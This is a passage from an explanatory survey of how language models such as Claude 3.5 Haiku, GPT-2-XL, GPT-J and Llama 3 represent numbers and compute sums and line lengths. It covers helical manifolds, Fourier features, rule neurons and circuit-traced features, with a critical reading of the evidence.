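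A linear probe on the third layer predicted the sum with a typical error of 0.28. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding the prediction gives the right integer about 93% of the time, so the value code here is almost precise enough for the readout described above. The strongest evidence is that the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 0.13% when Maltoni and Ferrara deleted the probe's direction, refitted the probe and deleted the new direction as well. Deleting random directions had no effect.

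A linear probe could also read the value from a digit code, by weighting the binary digits by 1, 2, 4 and so on. Deleting the probe's direction from a code with one entry per digit would mainly damage the highest digits, because they have the largest weights. Many answers should have stayed correct, so this code doesn't explain the collapse well. The deletion may have disrupted the model in some other way, and random directions are a weak control for that.

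Another of Maltoni and Ferrara's results points towards column addition. When the model had to write the highest digit first, training took much longer and was less stable. The order matters a great deal in column addition, because each digit depends on the carry from the digits below it, but it should matter less if the model computed the value of the whole sum and then converted it to digits. Maltoni and Ferrara respond that the regression works step by step and uses the digits already written. That is reasonable, but it makes their account harder to distinguish from column addition.

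Larger models may do arithmetic differently from this one, since they learn from ordinary text, with numbers in decimal. Maltoni and Ferrara suggest only that regression is likely to be one of the tools large models use. Levy and Geva doubt that large models calculate in value space, because of the single-digit errors they found in Llama 3 8B.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of a line's length

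Large models also calculate with quantities that never appear as numerals. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text whose lines have a maximum width. In one example the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42, so 8 are left. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, and Haiku predicts a line break.

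To do this, Haiku has to count the characters so far in the line, infer the line width from earlier lines, find the difference, and compare it with the length of the word it would write next. Tokens don't come with their lengths marked, so Haiku must have learned those too.

Counting the characters in a line means adding token lengths, like rulers laid end to end, but attention averages vectors instead of summing them. Gurnee and colleagues found that several heads in the first layer work around this by estimating the number of tokens. One of them attends only to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the attention still on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The heads multiply this number by an average length of about four characters and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.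 Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in the second layer refine this estimate, and eleven heads across both layers predict the count with an R² of 0.97.

In this documented case, a large model makes an estimate and then refines it. The refined estimate is more precise but not exact to the last digit. Probes fitted after the second layer still had a typical error of 5 characters.

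### Why the count lies on a curve

A linear probe can read Haiku's character count with an R² of 0.985, even though Haiku doesn't represent the count along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, similar to a helix. Six dimensions contain 95% of the curve's variation. When they replaced the activations in these dimensions with the average for a different count, Haiku's prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

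They give two reasons why a straight line wouldn't work as well. The first is that if 150 counts lie on a line with enough space between neighbours to tell them apart, the vectors for the largest counts have to be very long. The model also rescales its vectors between layers, which removes differences in length and leaves only differences in direction. On a curve, neighbouring counts can be far enough apart while all the vectors have a similar length.

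Makers of slide rules had a similar problem, because greater precision needs a longer scale. In 1878 the engineer George Fuller invented a rule with a scale that winds around a cylinder 50 times. It was as precise as a straight slide rule 25.4 metres long.

The second reason is that a curve makes it possible to compare two quantities by rotating one of them. Haiku does this to find out how close it is to the end of a line:

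1. At each line break, the activations encode the length of the line that has just ended, such as 50. At the current token, they encode the count so far, such as 42. Each quantity has its own curve.
2. An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one fixed matrix and the line break's vector by another. Together, the matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count of i points in the same direction as a width of i + ε. The offset ε is a small number that depends only on the head's weights.
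3. The head multiplies the two results entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum is largest when the width exceeds the count by ε.
4. A large sum gives the line break a large share of the head's attention. The head then passes on the information that the end of the line is near.

A circle shows why this works for any width. If a count i sits at the angle iθ and a width k at the angle kθ, and the head rotates the count by εθ, then the sum in step 3 is cos((k − i − ε)θ), which depends only on the difference between width and count. With ε = 8, the sum reaches its maximum of 1 for a count of 42 and a width of 50, and also for a count of 92 and a width of 100.

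If the character count and line width both lay on straight lines, the head could only multiply them, as Gurnee and colleagues explain. The product would be 42×50 = 2100 with 8 characters left on a 50-character line, and 80×100 = 8000 with 20 left on a 100-character line. No threshold on the product would reliably separate lines near their end from lines with more room. The formula 2nx − n² works for scoring tokens because n² is a fixed number for each token. Here a matrix would have to compute k² from k, which a linear operation can't do.

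A single circle gives a peak that is too wide for the task, however. If the circle holds 150 counts, θ is 2.4 degrees, and the sum is still 0.88 when 20 characters remain instead of 8. The extra dimensions of Haiku's curve make the peak narrower.

One head isn't enough either, because its response rises and then falls. Gurnee and colleagues found that one such head gives about the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Haiku therefore uses several heads with different offsets, usually in sets of about three. Each is most sensitive to a different part of the range, and together they distinguish all the values from 0 to 20.

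For the final decision, Haiku uses something closer to a pair of straight scales. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in separate directions, with only moderate curvature. A weighted sum of the two can therefore be used to determine whether the word fits. On real text, when a place with a line break was paired at random with a place without one, the sum was higher for the place with the break 91% of the time. The numbers run only from 1 to 15, so neither resolution nor vector length is much of a problem.

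Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to induce an error in the model. The heads that count characters sometimes attend to the string "@@", which marks a new starting point in some computer files. Inserting "@@" into the example text drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The error is useful evidence for their account because they predicted it from the mechanism.

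### The same curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, but other researchers have found similar curves in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that a linear probe for the character count reaches an R² of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.85 in Qwen3 8B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. Models also vary in how well they predict line breaks, and size doesn't explain the variation. The largest GPT-2 model got 20% of them right, while the smaller Pythia-410m got 64%.

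In the three stronger 8- to 9-billion-parameter models, the curve takes about 155 characters to go around once. T-Tech wrapped the text at 150 characters, so the curve makes only about one turn over a full line of text. Each count therefore has its own place on the curve, which is better understood as a bent number line than as a periodic component like the circle for last digits.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested how much this shape matters in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three main directions of the curve made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random directions had little effect. They then trained small additions to the model's weights to bring the curve closer to a perfect helix, without training the model on correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3.

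The cleaner helix explains only part of this improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied just the helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something else that the full improvement depends on.

Comparing a count with a target seems to be useful for more than line breaks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct uses a similar mechanism to estimate how much is left before a target length, for example when it has to write a sentence with a fixed number of words.

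### Whether this amounts to two sliding scales

Rotating one curve against another resembles moving one ruler along another. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues describe a linear map that "slides the character count curve along itself". A single linear map can't do this for most strongly curved lines, because each point needs a different change to move one step along. It can for a circle and for combinations of circles, which approximate Haiku's curve well, though not perfectly, because the curve represents large counts less finely than small ones.

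The main difference is that the user of a slide rule can shift the upper scale by any first operand, whereas training has fixed the offset of each head in Haiku. The heads are more like a few slide rules, each glued in one position, and the model finds the difference between count and width from how well the marks line up on each.

This is enough for detecting the end of a line, because only a short range of differences matters. Adding 36 and 59 this way would require sliding the scale for 36 by 59 places, and the next problem would require a different shift. A fixed matrix can't vary the shift, so the model would need either a separate head for every possible operand or an operation in which one operand determines how far the other rotates.

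## How models find the range and the last digit separately

Several models add by estimating the size of the sum, working out its last digit separately, and combining the two. Researchers have found this separation in the layers of GPT-2-XL, in single neurons of the Llama 3 models, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They are less sure how these models make the estimate, which matters for the comparison with a slide rule.

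### Layers that estimate and layers that settle remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260. The model has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. The questions had forms such as "Put together 15 and 93", and every answer was a single token. After fine-tuning, the model got 99.74% of new sums right.

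The logit lens tracks an answer through the model by applying the model's final readout to the residual stream after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the highest-scoring number was seldom correct but often within 10 of the right answer, and later layers corrected the remaining error.

They also applied the readout to what each attention layer and each feed-forward block adds to the stream. For 15+93, most feed-forward blocks raised the scores of numbers close to 108, and the block in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers. Nearly all the attention layers produced repeating patterns in the scores. In layer 40, for example, attention raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10.

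The readout gives one score for each number n from 0 to 520. Fourier analysis rewrites these scores as a constant plus 260 waves:

score(n) = c + Σ Aₖ cos(2πk(n − nₖ)/520)

Wave k repeats every 520/k numbers, has height Aₖ and peaks at nₖ. Only a few short-period waves were large, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Each of these periods fits into 10 a whole number of times, so these waves depend only on a number's last digit. The feed-forward blocks also produced large waves with long periods, but the attention layers did not.

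A long wave can give only an estimate, because it is almost flat near its peak. With a period of 520, the numbers next to the answer score only 0.007% of the wave's height below it. With a period of 10 the gap is 19%, and with a period of 2 the adjacent numbers are at the bottom of the wave. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave with period 520, the model was exactly right just over 3% of the time, and its answers followed a bell curve around the correct one. When they kept only the wave with period 2, its answers were correctly odd or even in 99.59% of cases.

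They then removed groups of waves to see which ones the model needs. They counted the 49 waves with periods above 10.5 as long and the other 211 as short. To remove a group, they replaced each layer's output with the nearest vector that adds nothing to those waves. The table gives the model's accuracy, which was 99.7% before any removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward blocks | From both |
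|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Feed-forward blocks therefore do most of the estimating, and attention layers contribute most of the information about remainders. The errors are consistent with this. Without long waves in the feed-forward blocks, the wrong answers were off by multiples of 10, so the last digit was still correct. Removing short waves from the attention layers instead led to wrong answers that were off by less than 6.

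The last column shows that the division isn't strict. Removing the short waves lowers accuracy by 21 points when they are taken from attention and 2 when they are taken from the feed-forward blocks, but by 73 when they are taken from both, so each component can partly make up for the other. The pattern is similar for the long waves, with drops of 1, 64 and 94 points. Attention must therefore also contribute to the estimate, although Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the feed-forward blocks alone.

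The long waves also include periods near 50 and 100, which carry information about the tens digit, so errors of 10, 50 or 100 could come from losing the tens digit as easily as from losing an estimate of size. The experiment separates the last digit from coarser information, but it doesn't show that the coarser information is a single quantity.

### What pretraining contributes

GPT-2-XL did not learn the short waves from addition problems. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on those problems from random starting weights, it reached 94.44% accuracy, but neither its number vectors nor its layer outputs contained strong short waves. All its wrong answers were off by 1 or 2, so it apparently learned only to estimate, but very precisely. If its errors before rounding followed a bell curve, a typical error of 0.26 would give that accuracy. Maltoni and Ferrara's probe had a similar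 error on their small transformer, which was also trained only on arithmetic.

Pretrained number vectors greatly improved a smaller network's accuracy. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained on the sums from scratch. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the token vectors from ordinary pretraining, froze them, and started all the other weights at random, it reached 100% in each of five runs. The pretrained vectors of GPT-2-XL and several other models contain the same periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

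This is strong evidence that a model learns something about numbers from text that makes addition easier to learn. The evidence that the periodic components are responsible is weaker, because pretrained vectors also reflect the size of numbers, while random ones don't. Removing only the short-period components from the pretrained vectors before training would separate their effect from the effect of size.

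The short waves also appear without fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues found them in the layer outputs of GPT-J and Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, after giving each only four worked examples in the prompt. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, and Phi-2's in 73%.

### Neurons that act as rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without fine-tuning them. The prompts were bare calculations such as "226-68=" and covered all four arithmetic operations, with operands up to 300 and single-token answers. The researchers traced the calculation on problems the model solved correctly.

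Activation patching showed that few attention heads matter for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, one head copies the first operand to the "=" token, another copies the second, and a third copies the operation sign. The feed-forward blocks from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer.

Attention therefore mainly moves information between positions in Llama 3 8B, whereas in GPT-2-XL it seemed to determine remainders. The findings may be compatible, because the GPT-2-XL prompts continue with the word "Answer" after the second number. Feed-forward blocks could compute a remainder there, and attention could then move it to the last position. A Llama 3 8B prompt such as "226-68=" has no intermediate position where this could happen, since "=" is the only token after the second number.

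Nikankin and colleagues next patched single neurons, and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for each operation. To find out what a neuron does, they tested it against a list of candidate rules:

1. They recorded the neuron's activation at the "=" for every pair of operands.
2. For rules about the result, they multiplied each activation by the amount that the neuron's output vector adds to the score of the correct answer.
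3. They counted the pairs that the rule covers and selected the same number of pairs with the highest values.
4. They assigned the rule to the neuron if at least 60% of the selected pairs were ones the rule covers.

A range rule covers operands or results within an interval, such as 150 to 180. A remainder rule covers numbers that leave a given remainder after division. A digit-pattern rule covers numbers with particular digits in particular places, such as numbers that end in 5. The table shows four neurons from Llama 3 8B.

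| Operation | A rule the neuron matches | Numbers it raises most |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Sum from 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| Addition | Sum with 6 as its tens digit | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Subtraction | Result divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| Addition | First operand from 0 to 50 | 922, 169, 322, 258 |

The last neuron promotes numbers unrelated to its rule. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that neurons like this one, which respond to a single operand, often pass information to later neurons instead of promoting an answer.

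Ninety-one percent of the important neurons matched at least one rule, but a match is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. "The first operand is even" covers half of all pairs, so a neuron that doesn't respond to evenness would still overlap with the rule by about 50%, not far below the 60% threshold. Results from 150 to 180 make up only about 9% of the subtractions, so a 60% overlap with that rule is very unlikely to happen by chance.

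### How the rules combine

A model answers 226−68 by combining several rules, none of which gives the answer alone. One neuron slightly raises the scores of the 31 numbers from 150 to 180. Other neurons do the same for numbers ending in 8, which in this range are 158, 168 and 178. A rule for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 would single out 158 from these three. These small increases add up, and the correct answer gets the highest total score.

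Combining the last digit with remainders after division by other numbers would let a model use a much rougher estimate. For example, the combination of the last digit and the remainder after division by 3 repeats only every 30 numbers, so the estimate could be off by up to 15 instead of 5. Nikankin and colleagues found remainder rules for division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15, so a model could in principle tolerate much larger errors, but they did not show that it combines remainders this way systematically.

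To test whether the rules matter, the researchers set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy on problems the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on problems it doesn't cover. They also chose neurons to switch off for each problem. Accuracy fell much more when the neurons' rules applied to the operands or the result than when they switched off equally many neurons whose rules didn't apply. The rules therefore predict which neurons a calculation needs.

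Nikankin and colleagues report that the parts they identified, which include all the feed-forward blocks, account for 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance. They calculate this figure by dividing the correct answer's logit by the highest logit, then rescaling the result so that 0 means no useful parts and 1 means the full model. It is therefore not an accuracy. If the correct answer, 158, had a logit of 19 and 168 had a logit of 20, the model would answer wrongly, but the ratio before rescaling would be 0.95.

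Their explanation of the model's mistakes is less developed. They expected the problems it gets wrong to have fewer matching neurons, but these problems had more on average. The neurons' total push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on these problems, but that nearly restates the fact that the model got them wrong, and doesn't explain why the neurons push less.

### When the rules form

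The developers of Pythia-6.9B published copies of the model from many stages of training. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies from step 23,000, the earliest whose arithmetic they considered good, to the last step, 143,000. The final set of rule neurons formed gradually over this period. At each stage, the neurons that already had their final rule made up, on average, 79% of the total contribution from all rule neurons.

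Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the rules are the main mechanism from early in training and don't replace an earlier method.

This holds only for the problems Pythia-6.9B can solve. After training, it answers 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions correctly, while Llama 3 8B answers 97% and 96%. A model that has learned arithmetic well might go through a later change that Pythia-6.9B never reached. The copies before step 23,000 could also have used another method for the few problems they solved.

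### The same neurons in code and word problems

In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues tested whether these neurons depend on how a problem is written. They gave Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama 3.2 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The format affected accuracy. Llama 3 8B solved 97% of the multiplications written as code, 75% of those written as symbols and 65% of those written as word problems.

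For each of the three formats, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The lists overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons are also the most widely shared. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance in all three formats, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

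They then looked at problems that Llama 3 8B solved when written as code or as word problems, but not when written in symbols. Copying the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one fixed over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons fixed almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude from this that failures come from the state of a shared mechanism, not from separate mechanisms. The repair shows that the later layers can use these activations in either format, but it doesn't show where the failure began. The neurons write the answer to the residual stream, so copying their activations from a successful run supplies the right answer even if the failed run went wrong earlier, for example by misreading an operand.

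The neurons also don't match exactly the same rules in every format. In Llama 3 8B, 54% of the shared addition neurons matched the same types of rule in all three formats, compared with only 20% to 25% for the other operations. Overlap was much higher when Naganna and colleagues gave credit for partial agreement, and it was well above chance.

For addition written in symbols, they counted 808 shared neurons that matched a digit pattern in the result, 596 that matched a remainder and 387 that matched a range, though one neuron can appear in several counts. Some of the digit patterns concern the tens or hundreds digit, as in the neuron that raises 164 and 363, so Llama 3 8B has rules for more than the range and the last digit.

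### Features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) avoids this problem by training a second network to imitate the feed-forward blocks. Its units, called features, are easier to interpret because the training penalises having many of them active at once. The network for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

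For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer's logit. They draw these contributions as a graph, then simplify it by dropping weak connections and grouping similar features by hand. Because the imitation is imperfect, they treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features' contributions in Haiku itself. In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

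Addition suits the method well, because one can check what a feature does on every two-digit problem. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99. An operand plot shows a feature's activation at the "=" for each pair, with a on one axis and b on the other. These shapes are the most useful:

- A band parallel to an axis means that the feature responds to one operand, such as a number near 59.
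- A diagonal band means that it responds to the sum, and a wider band means lower precision.
- A grid of points ten apart means that it responds to the last digits of both operands.
- A single patch means that both operands must be near particular values.

### From 36 and 59 to 95

Haiku calculates 36+59 along separate paths that meet near the end. People assigned the labels below by reading operand plots, so the values in the rough path are approximate centres and need not sum exactly.

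| Stage | Rough path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| One operand | Near 57 | Ends in 9 |
| Both operands | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

In the graph, features for the sum's range and its last digit activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and together they raise the score of the answer. A path of intermediate precision also helps determine the size of the sum. As in Llama 3 8B, almost no feature represents the full solution until the last layers.

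The features in the middle row work like entries in a table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why Haiku needs them. Before its threshold, a feature's activation is a weighted sum of its inputs, so when those inputs describe the operands separately, it is one term for a plus another for b. It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

where f is the value before the threshold. Suppose the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3. Both terms on the left are then positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too, and the feature is also active for 1+3 or 2+4. No feature can therefore respond to every sum of 5, and to nothing else, in one step. The model first has to detect particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, and then collect those that give the same result.

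The same argument applies to the approximate sum, "near 92". Haiku can't get from the operands to a range of sums in one step, so it first detects combinations of approximate operands, such as "near 36 plus near 60". This part of the calculation is more like looking up an entry in a coarse addition table than sliding one scale along another.

### Suppressing one path at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activation of one group of features at a time. Reversing the last-digit features of either operand suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. Reversing the rough features of the operands did the opposite. This is good evidence that the paths are largely independent.

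The answers changed less predictably. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the feature for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if the remaining 9 had replaced the 6. By that logic, reversing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6+6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into these numbers.

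Reversing the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" spread Haiku's predictions over a range of about 5 numbers. This suggests the other paths are precise enough on this problem for the last digit to determine the answer.

### The same addition in journal dates

Haiku also uses the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" in text that contains no sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45.

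The graph for the journal reference contains five of the features that Lindsey and colleagues had already seen in simple sums. Other features represent when the journal was founded, some for a year around 1960 and others for a year ending in 0. So Haiku seems to split even a remembered number into a rough value and a last digit.

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This result is more convincing than the suppression experiments with 36+59 because the researchers could predict that the year should end in 8. The unchanged century and decade also show that the rough path and the last-digit path remain separate here.

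Haiku can also use these features for an intermediate step in a calculation. In the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4+5 push Haiku towards answering 9. Other features, which respond to a longer expression, help it multiply the 9 by 3, and it answers 27.

Haiku describes its method differently. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how it produced 95 in that conversation and found the same rough and last-digit features. They argue that Haiku learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that it can't observe. Its description is correct that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, but the traced paths contain no carry. The graph is incomplete, so a carry could exist elsewhere in the model, but Haiku's description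 isn't evidence of one.

### A scale or a set of range detectors

The rough path could be a continuous scale, like the one on a slide rule, or a set of detectors that each respond to a limited range. A linear probe can't tell these apart. Suppose a model has a detector centred on every multiple of 10, and each one's activation falls from 1 at its centre to 0 at a distance of 10. For a sum of 92, the detector for 90 has an activation of 0.8, the one for 100 has 0.2, and the rest have 0. Then

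90 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 92

so a weighted sum recovers the value exactly, even though no part of the model varies in proportion to it.

The methods in this section have the opposite bias and can make a scale look like a set of detectors. Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that favours features active on few inputs, which may split a continuous quantity into overlapping pieces. Nikankin and colleagues label a neuron by the problems on which it is most active. If a neuron's activation rose steadily as the first operand increased from 0 to 300, its highest values would all be at the upper end, and this method would label it a detector for roughly 200 to 300.

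Even so, the later layers of Llama 3 8B seem to contain detectors. The addition neuron in the earlier table raises 254 and nearby numbers the most, instead of raising numbers more the larger they are. Switching off a rule's neurons also hurts performance more on the problems that rule covers, whereas damage to a single scale should affect sums of every size. These detectors could still take their input from a scale. For instance, Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in the first feed-forward block that is active for all numbers above 100, not just those in a limited range.

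A threshold feature would also be the simplest to compute from two value codes. It could detect "above 90" in one step by adding the two values and comparing the total with a threshold, which the constraint that rules out "near 92" allows. Its operand plot would be active everywhere on one side of a diagonal line. The traced path for 36+59 instead includes a feature whose plot shows a patch, which is evidence for detectors. However, the penalty biases this evidence against thresholds, because it discourages features that are active on half of all problems. Operand plots of Haiku's own neurons would avoid that bias.

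Either a scale or a set of detectors could produce the wave with a period of 520 in GPT-2-XL, because any smooth hump of scores around the correct answer contains such a wave.

Mixing two estimates would be a better test. One could record the rough-path activations for sums of 72 and 112, average them, and insert the result into a third problem whose answer ends in 2. If the rough path represents sums on a scale, the scores should peak at 92, the average of the two. If it uses detectors, both patterns would be active at half strength, and the scores should peak at 72 and 112, with a dip between them. The two sums have to be further apart than the width of a detector, or the peaks would merge. All three numbers end in 2, so the last-digit path would raise their scores equally.

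## Periodic codes and exact addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to find the last digit of a sum with table-like features for particular pairs of final digits. A model can also find the last digit by rotation. If it places numbers on a circle that repeats every 10, it can turn the point for 36 by the angle for 59 to reach the point for 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two-digit numbers this way, on several circles at once.

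### A line and four circles

They first studied how GPT-J represents single numbers. They ran it on the 360 integers from 0 to 359, recorded the residual stream after the first layer, and applied Fourier analysis to the vectors. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10. The wave with period 2 vanished when they added one more integer, probably because Fourier analysis of 361 numbers has no wave with a period of exactly 2 and spreads that wave over neighbouring periods.

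The first principal component of GPT-J's number representations increases roughly linearly with the number from 0 to 99, then jumps sharply at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different region. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore fit their formula only to operands below 100. Their results may not hold for numbers such as 136 or 259, even though GPT-J also reads those as single tokens.

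For the numbers 0 to 9, the distance between two numbers' vectors grows in proportion to the gap between the numbers. For 0 to 99, it grows more slowly, with a ripple every 10 numbers. Placing the numbers on a logarithmic scale could cause this flattening, but so could placing them on circles, because two points on a circle are never more than one diameter apart.

To describe both patterns at once, they used nine quantities for each number a:

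B(a) = (a, cos 2πa/2, sin 2πa/2, cos 2πa/5, sin 2πa/5, cos 2πa/10, sin 2πa/10, cos 2πa/100, sin 2πa/100)

The model's vector for a is then approximately

h(a) ≈ C · B(a)

where C is a matrix that they fit by linear regression, separately for each layer. Its nine columns are the directions in which the activations move as the nine quantities change. (The sine with period 2 is 0 for every integer, so only eight of them matter.) They chose the period of 100 partly because long waves were strong in the data and partly because people count in tens. With one circle, the formula describes an ordinary helix. With four circles that share a single line, they call it a generalized helix.

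### What the line adds

The researchers tested the formula by patching. In 12+59, for example, they replaced the vector at 12 with the formula's vector for 36 and measured how much the logit of 95, the answer to 36+59, rose. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of problems that the model could solve. The table gives the rise in GPT-J's best layer for addition and three other tasks. The first row uses the real vector for the number, and the last uses only its first nine principal components.

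| Replacement vector | a+b | a−23 | a divided by 5, rounded down | a×1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real vector | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Line and four circles | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Four circles only | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| Powers of a up to the ninth | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 |

For addition, the full formula achieves 86% of the real vector's effect, and the circles alone achieve 82%. This small difference is only weak evidence that the line adds little, because operands below 100 are a poor test of it. The circle with period 100 already gives each of these operands its own point, and its sine wave has a correlation of −0.78 with the number over this range. The line and this circle also occupy similar directions in GPT-J's activations.

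The line matters more for the sum, which can be as large as 198. The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide 100, so 35 and 135 fall at the same point on each of the four circles, and more precision on the circles can't separate them. The line can separate them as long as its error is less than 50. GPT-J may have a second way to distinguish such numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many late neurons affect the logits in a wave with a period of about 200, but Fourier analysis over this range would also show such a wave if the effect were simply linear.

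The last two tasks depend less on the circles. For division by 5, a smooth curve without circles does as well as the whole helix. In both tasks, nine principal components do better than either, so GPT-J must also use something about numbers that the formula leaves out.

Several checks support the formula for addition. It still worked when the researchers fit it to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%, and it failed when they shuffled the numbers before fitting. When they fit the circle with period 100 without the numbers ending in 3, those numbers still fell roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. Removing the helix's directions from the operand's vector damaged GPT-J's addition about as much as removing the whole vector. The patching results were similar in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

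### Adding by turning a circle

Let α = 2πa/T and β = 2πb/T be the angles of two operands on a circle with period T. The school formulas for adding angles give the point for their sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

Adding 1 moves a number 36 degrees around the circle with period 10 and 3.6 degrees around the circle with period 100. The calculation for 36+59 is as follows.

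| | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of 36 | 216° | 129.6° |
| Point for 36 | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.64, 0.77) |
| Angle of 59 | 324° | 212.4° |
| Point for 59 | (0.81, −0.59) | (−0.84, −0.54) |
| Point from the formulas | (−1, 0) | (0.95, −0.31) |
| Angle of that point | 180° | 342° |
| Reading | ends in 5 | 95 or 195 |

The model only has to multiply coordinates and add the products, without working out an angle. It also needs no carry from the units digit, because the larger circle turns through the full amounts, 36 steps and then 59, which gives the correct tens digit.

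Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. They take the idea from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who found it in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock.

Rotation is an analog operation, like sliding. On a round slide rule, the user turns one scale against another, and with evenly spaced marks this would add the numbers. The precision is limited in the same way as on a straight rule. The circle with period 100 alone gives the right number only if the angle is correct to within 1.8 degrees.

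A second circle relaxes this requirement tenfold. Even if every angle is off by almost 18 degrees, the circle with period 10 gives the right last digit and the circle with period 100 gives the value to within 5. Together they give the exact answer, up to multiples of 100.

The logits can again combine these readings. If each circle has a radius of 1, it can add cos(2π(95 − m)/T) to the score of every candidate m. The next table shows how much lower some wrong answers would then score than the correct answer, 95.

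| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.002 | 2.88 |
| 97 | 0 | 1.81 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 2.51 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 4.05 |
| 105 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 195 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in GPT-2-XL, the short waves separate nearby numbers, while the long wave barely does. But only the circle with period 100 separates 95 from 105, and only the line separates 95 from 195.

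### How much of the rotation has been traced

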